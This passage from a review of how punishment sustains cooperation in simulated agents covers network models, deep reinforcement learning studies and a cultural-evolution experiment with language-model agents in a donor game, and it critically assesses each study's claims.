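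Fixed neighbours protect punishers in the imitation models of Helbing and colleagues, but here they have the opposite effect. Agents punish because others would fine them for not doing so, and a lattice reduces the number of witnesses. Replacing some links with random ones lowered vengefulness further, since neighbours then had fewer neighbours in common.

In scale-free networks with 1,000 agents and five heavily connected hubs, no norm formed. Punishing so many defectors lowered the hubs' scores, so they became less vengeful, until penalties for not punishing made them more vengeful again. Most of the other agents scored higher than the hubs they were linked to, so they had no reason to change their strategies. Agents in these networks stopped defecting only after Mahmoud and colleagues changed both the model and the learning rule.

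### Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of a simple Q-learner with a neural network, so agents can respond to more information. Three studies use it in games with punishment, but they differ in which decisions they leave to the agents. The studies are Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*; Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*; and the spatial public goods study by Yang and colleagues.

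| | Dasgupta and Musolesi | Tang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to punish | Each agent | A fixed formula inside each agent | Nobody, as fines are automatic |
| Who pays | The punisher, who gets some or all of it back if the target defected | The punisher | Nobody |
| What agents learn | Whether to cooperate, whether to punish and sometimes whom to play with | Whether to cooperate and which actions harm them | Whether to contribute |
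| What the designer supplies | The definition of a deserved fine, and rewards for imposing one | When to punish and how hard | The fine and its size |

#### Punishing when it pays

Only Dasgupta and Musolesi let their main agents learn whether to punish. Five agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Each agent has one network for playing, another for punishing and, in some versions, a third for choosing partners by reputation. Depending on the version, an agent can fine its own partner (direct punishment), an agent in another pair (third-party punishment), or both.

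A fine takes 3 from the target and costs the punisher 10. If the target defected, the punisher also receives a reward. In one scheme the reward is 7, which leaves a net cost of 3, and in the other it is 12, which leaves a profit of 2.

When punishing had a net cost of 3, agents did not learn to punish, and no version of the population learned to cooperate. Every version learned to cooperate when punishing earned a profit of 2. Fining a defector also raised an agent's reputation by 2, and agents could choose partners with good reputations, but this was not enough to make them learn to punish at a net cost. Agents stayed with their partners for ten rounds, so a punisher could in principle have benefited from a partner's improved behaviour. Having a separate network for each decision may make it harder for agents to learn that punishing can bring this later benefit.

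In the successful scheme, agents learned to punish for a profit. Paying punishers usually gives them a reason to fine cooperators too, as bonuses did in the human experiment described earlier. The designer prevented this by giving nothing back for fining a cooperator, so the punisher bears the full cost of 10. This is possible because the simulation's rules already determine who deserves a fine.

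Agents still had to discover this. Under direct punishment, they often fined cooperators at first and began to concentrate on defectors only after about 140 episodes. Cooperation rose rapidly at around episode 350. Fines then became rare because there were few defectors left to profit from, which weakened the pressure on those that remained. Third-party punishment eventually led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most. But agents in both of these versions kept fining some cooperators, so populations with only direct punishment earned more in total.

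#### Learning what to punish

Tang and colleagues do not reward agents for punishing. Each agent first trains a network to identify which of another agent's actions would harm it most. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. A formula then sets the fine in proportion to the harm, and lowers the probability of punishing if earlier fines have not reduced defection. The agent's learned policy chooses its actions in the game but does not control punishment.

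One of their tests is a public goods game with n = 5 and r = 3, the values used in the worked examples above. If every agent always punishes, contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.4 and spares it a fine of f from each of the other four. The learning rule therefore pushes it towards contributing when

4f − 0.4 > 0

or when f is above 0.1. The punishment cost c does not appear because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes. In the simulations, agents all cooperated with fines of 0.3 or more at every cost tested, up to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only if the cost was 0.4 or less, so a high cost can still interfere with learning when the fine is small.

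The cost drops out of the calculation only because agents cannot refuse to pay it. The calculation therefore assumes that second-order free riding cannot occur, although Tang and colleagues present it as a proof that their agents converge to cooperation.

The agents do learn what counts as defection, and cooperation depends on learning it well. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The agents' joint reward was 24.6 with the trained defection detector and 0.01 when a random network replaced it. In a foraging game with 12 agents, the same replacement reduced joint reward from 439 to 61. When both sides were learning, punishing every defection gave almost the same results as adapting the probability of punishment. Adapting it helped against opponents that never changed, because it stopped agents from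 wasting reward on punishing them.

Tang and colleagues also gave agents trained with several standard learning methods the option to punish by giving up some of their own reward. Most did not learn to use it effectively. One method, D3C, did well in several games, but it mixes the agents' rewards, so its success may not have come from punishing. Another method rewards agents for punishing, and in the Coin Game it led both agents to punish every action and collect no coins.

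#### Fines that nobody imposes

In the study by Yang and colleagues, 40,000 agents play the public goods game on a square lattice. Each uses proximal policy optimisation to decide whether to contribute. This method adjusts a neural network's choices in small steps towards those that earned more than expected. The rules fine a defector an amount p for each neighbour who contributes.

Contributing changes an agent's total payoff across its five groups by r − 5. If two of its four neighbours contribute, the agent also avoids a fine of 2p by contributing, so contributing gives the higher payoff when r is above 5 − 2p. This simple estimate is fairly close to the simulated thresholds.

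| Fine per contributing neighbour (p) | r above which contributing pays, with two contributing neighbours | r at which cooperation took hold in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The trained agents thus behave much like best responders in an evenly mixed population. Without fines, they hardly cooperate until contributing returns at least what the agent puts in, and having fixed neighbours does not help them cooperate as it helps imitators. Very large fines made the results erratic. With p = 1.1, everyone cooperated at r = 3.0 and nobody did at r = 3.1.

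At r = 4.3 and p = 0.5, all the agents cooperated within about 20 iterations. Yang and colleagues compare this with about 68% cooperation among imitators using the Fermi rule and 45% among Q-learners, but both groups appear to have played without fines. Without fines, the trained agents ended at 0% cooperation. The fine therefore accounts for their cooperation, and the study is not evidence that policy optimisation sustains cooperation better than imitation.

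### Language models that pass on strategies

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used a design close to Axelrod's, with the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o as the players. Much more capable models have since replaced all three, so the differences between them are now mainly of historical interest.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, twelve copies of one model play a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form pairs. One member of each pair decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, but donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round and a little of what earlier donors in the chain gave. After the game, the six highest earners survive. Six new agents see the survivors' strategies and scores, and modify those strategies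 to write their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times for each model.

Without punishment, only Claude's average earnings improved over the generations, and only three of its five runs succeeded. In those three runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed.

In a second version, donors could also spend any amount to take twice as much from the recipient. The prompt gave agents this option and a reminder that others might punish them too, but they received no reward for punishing.

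| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect of the option on final earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

The Claude agents gained the most from the option to punish, although they imposed only about four fines in roughly 7,200 encounters (0.06%) across five runs. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the warning in the prompt may have encouraged larger donations from the start. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because there were only five runs and they differed widely. The Gemini agents punished in about one encounter in seven and became poorer as a result.

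The successful agents mostly disciplined one another by giving less. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation, for example, cut its donation to anyone who had given less than 24% in the previous round. A smaller donation hurts only its recipient, unlike a withheld contribution in a public goods game, which hurts everyone in the group. It also saves the donor money, although the next donor may see only that the gift was small and give little in return.

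Inheriting strategies is a form of imitation, but new agents revise what they copy, using a model already trained on large amounts of human writing. The model's weights do not change during the game. Because of this earlier training, a first-generation agent can punish before it has any experience of the game, and the experiment cannot separate what the agents worked out over ten generations from what the model had already learned in training about rewarding cooperation and punishing selfishness.
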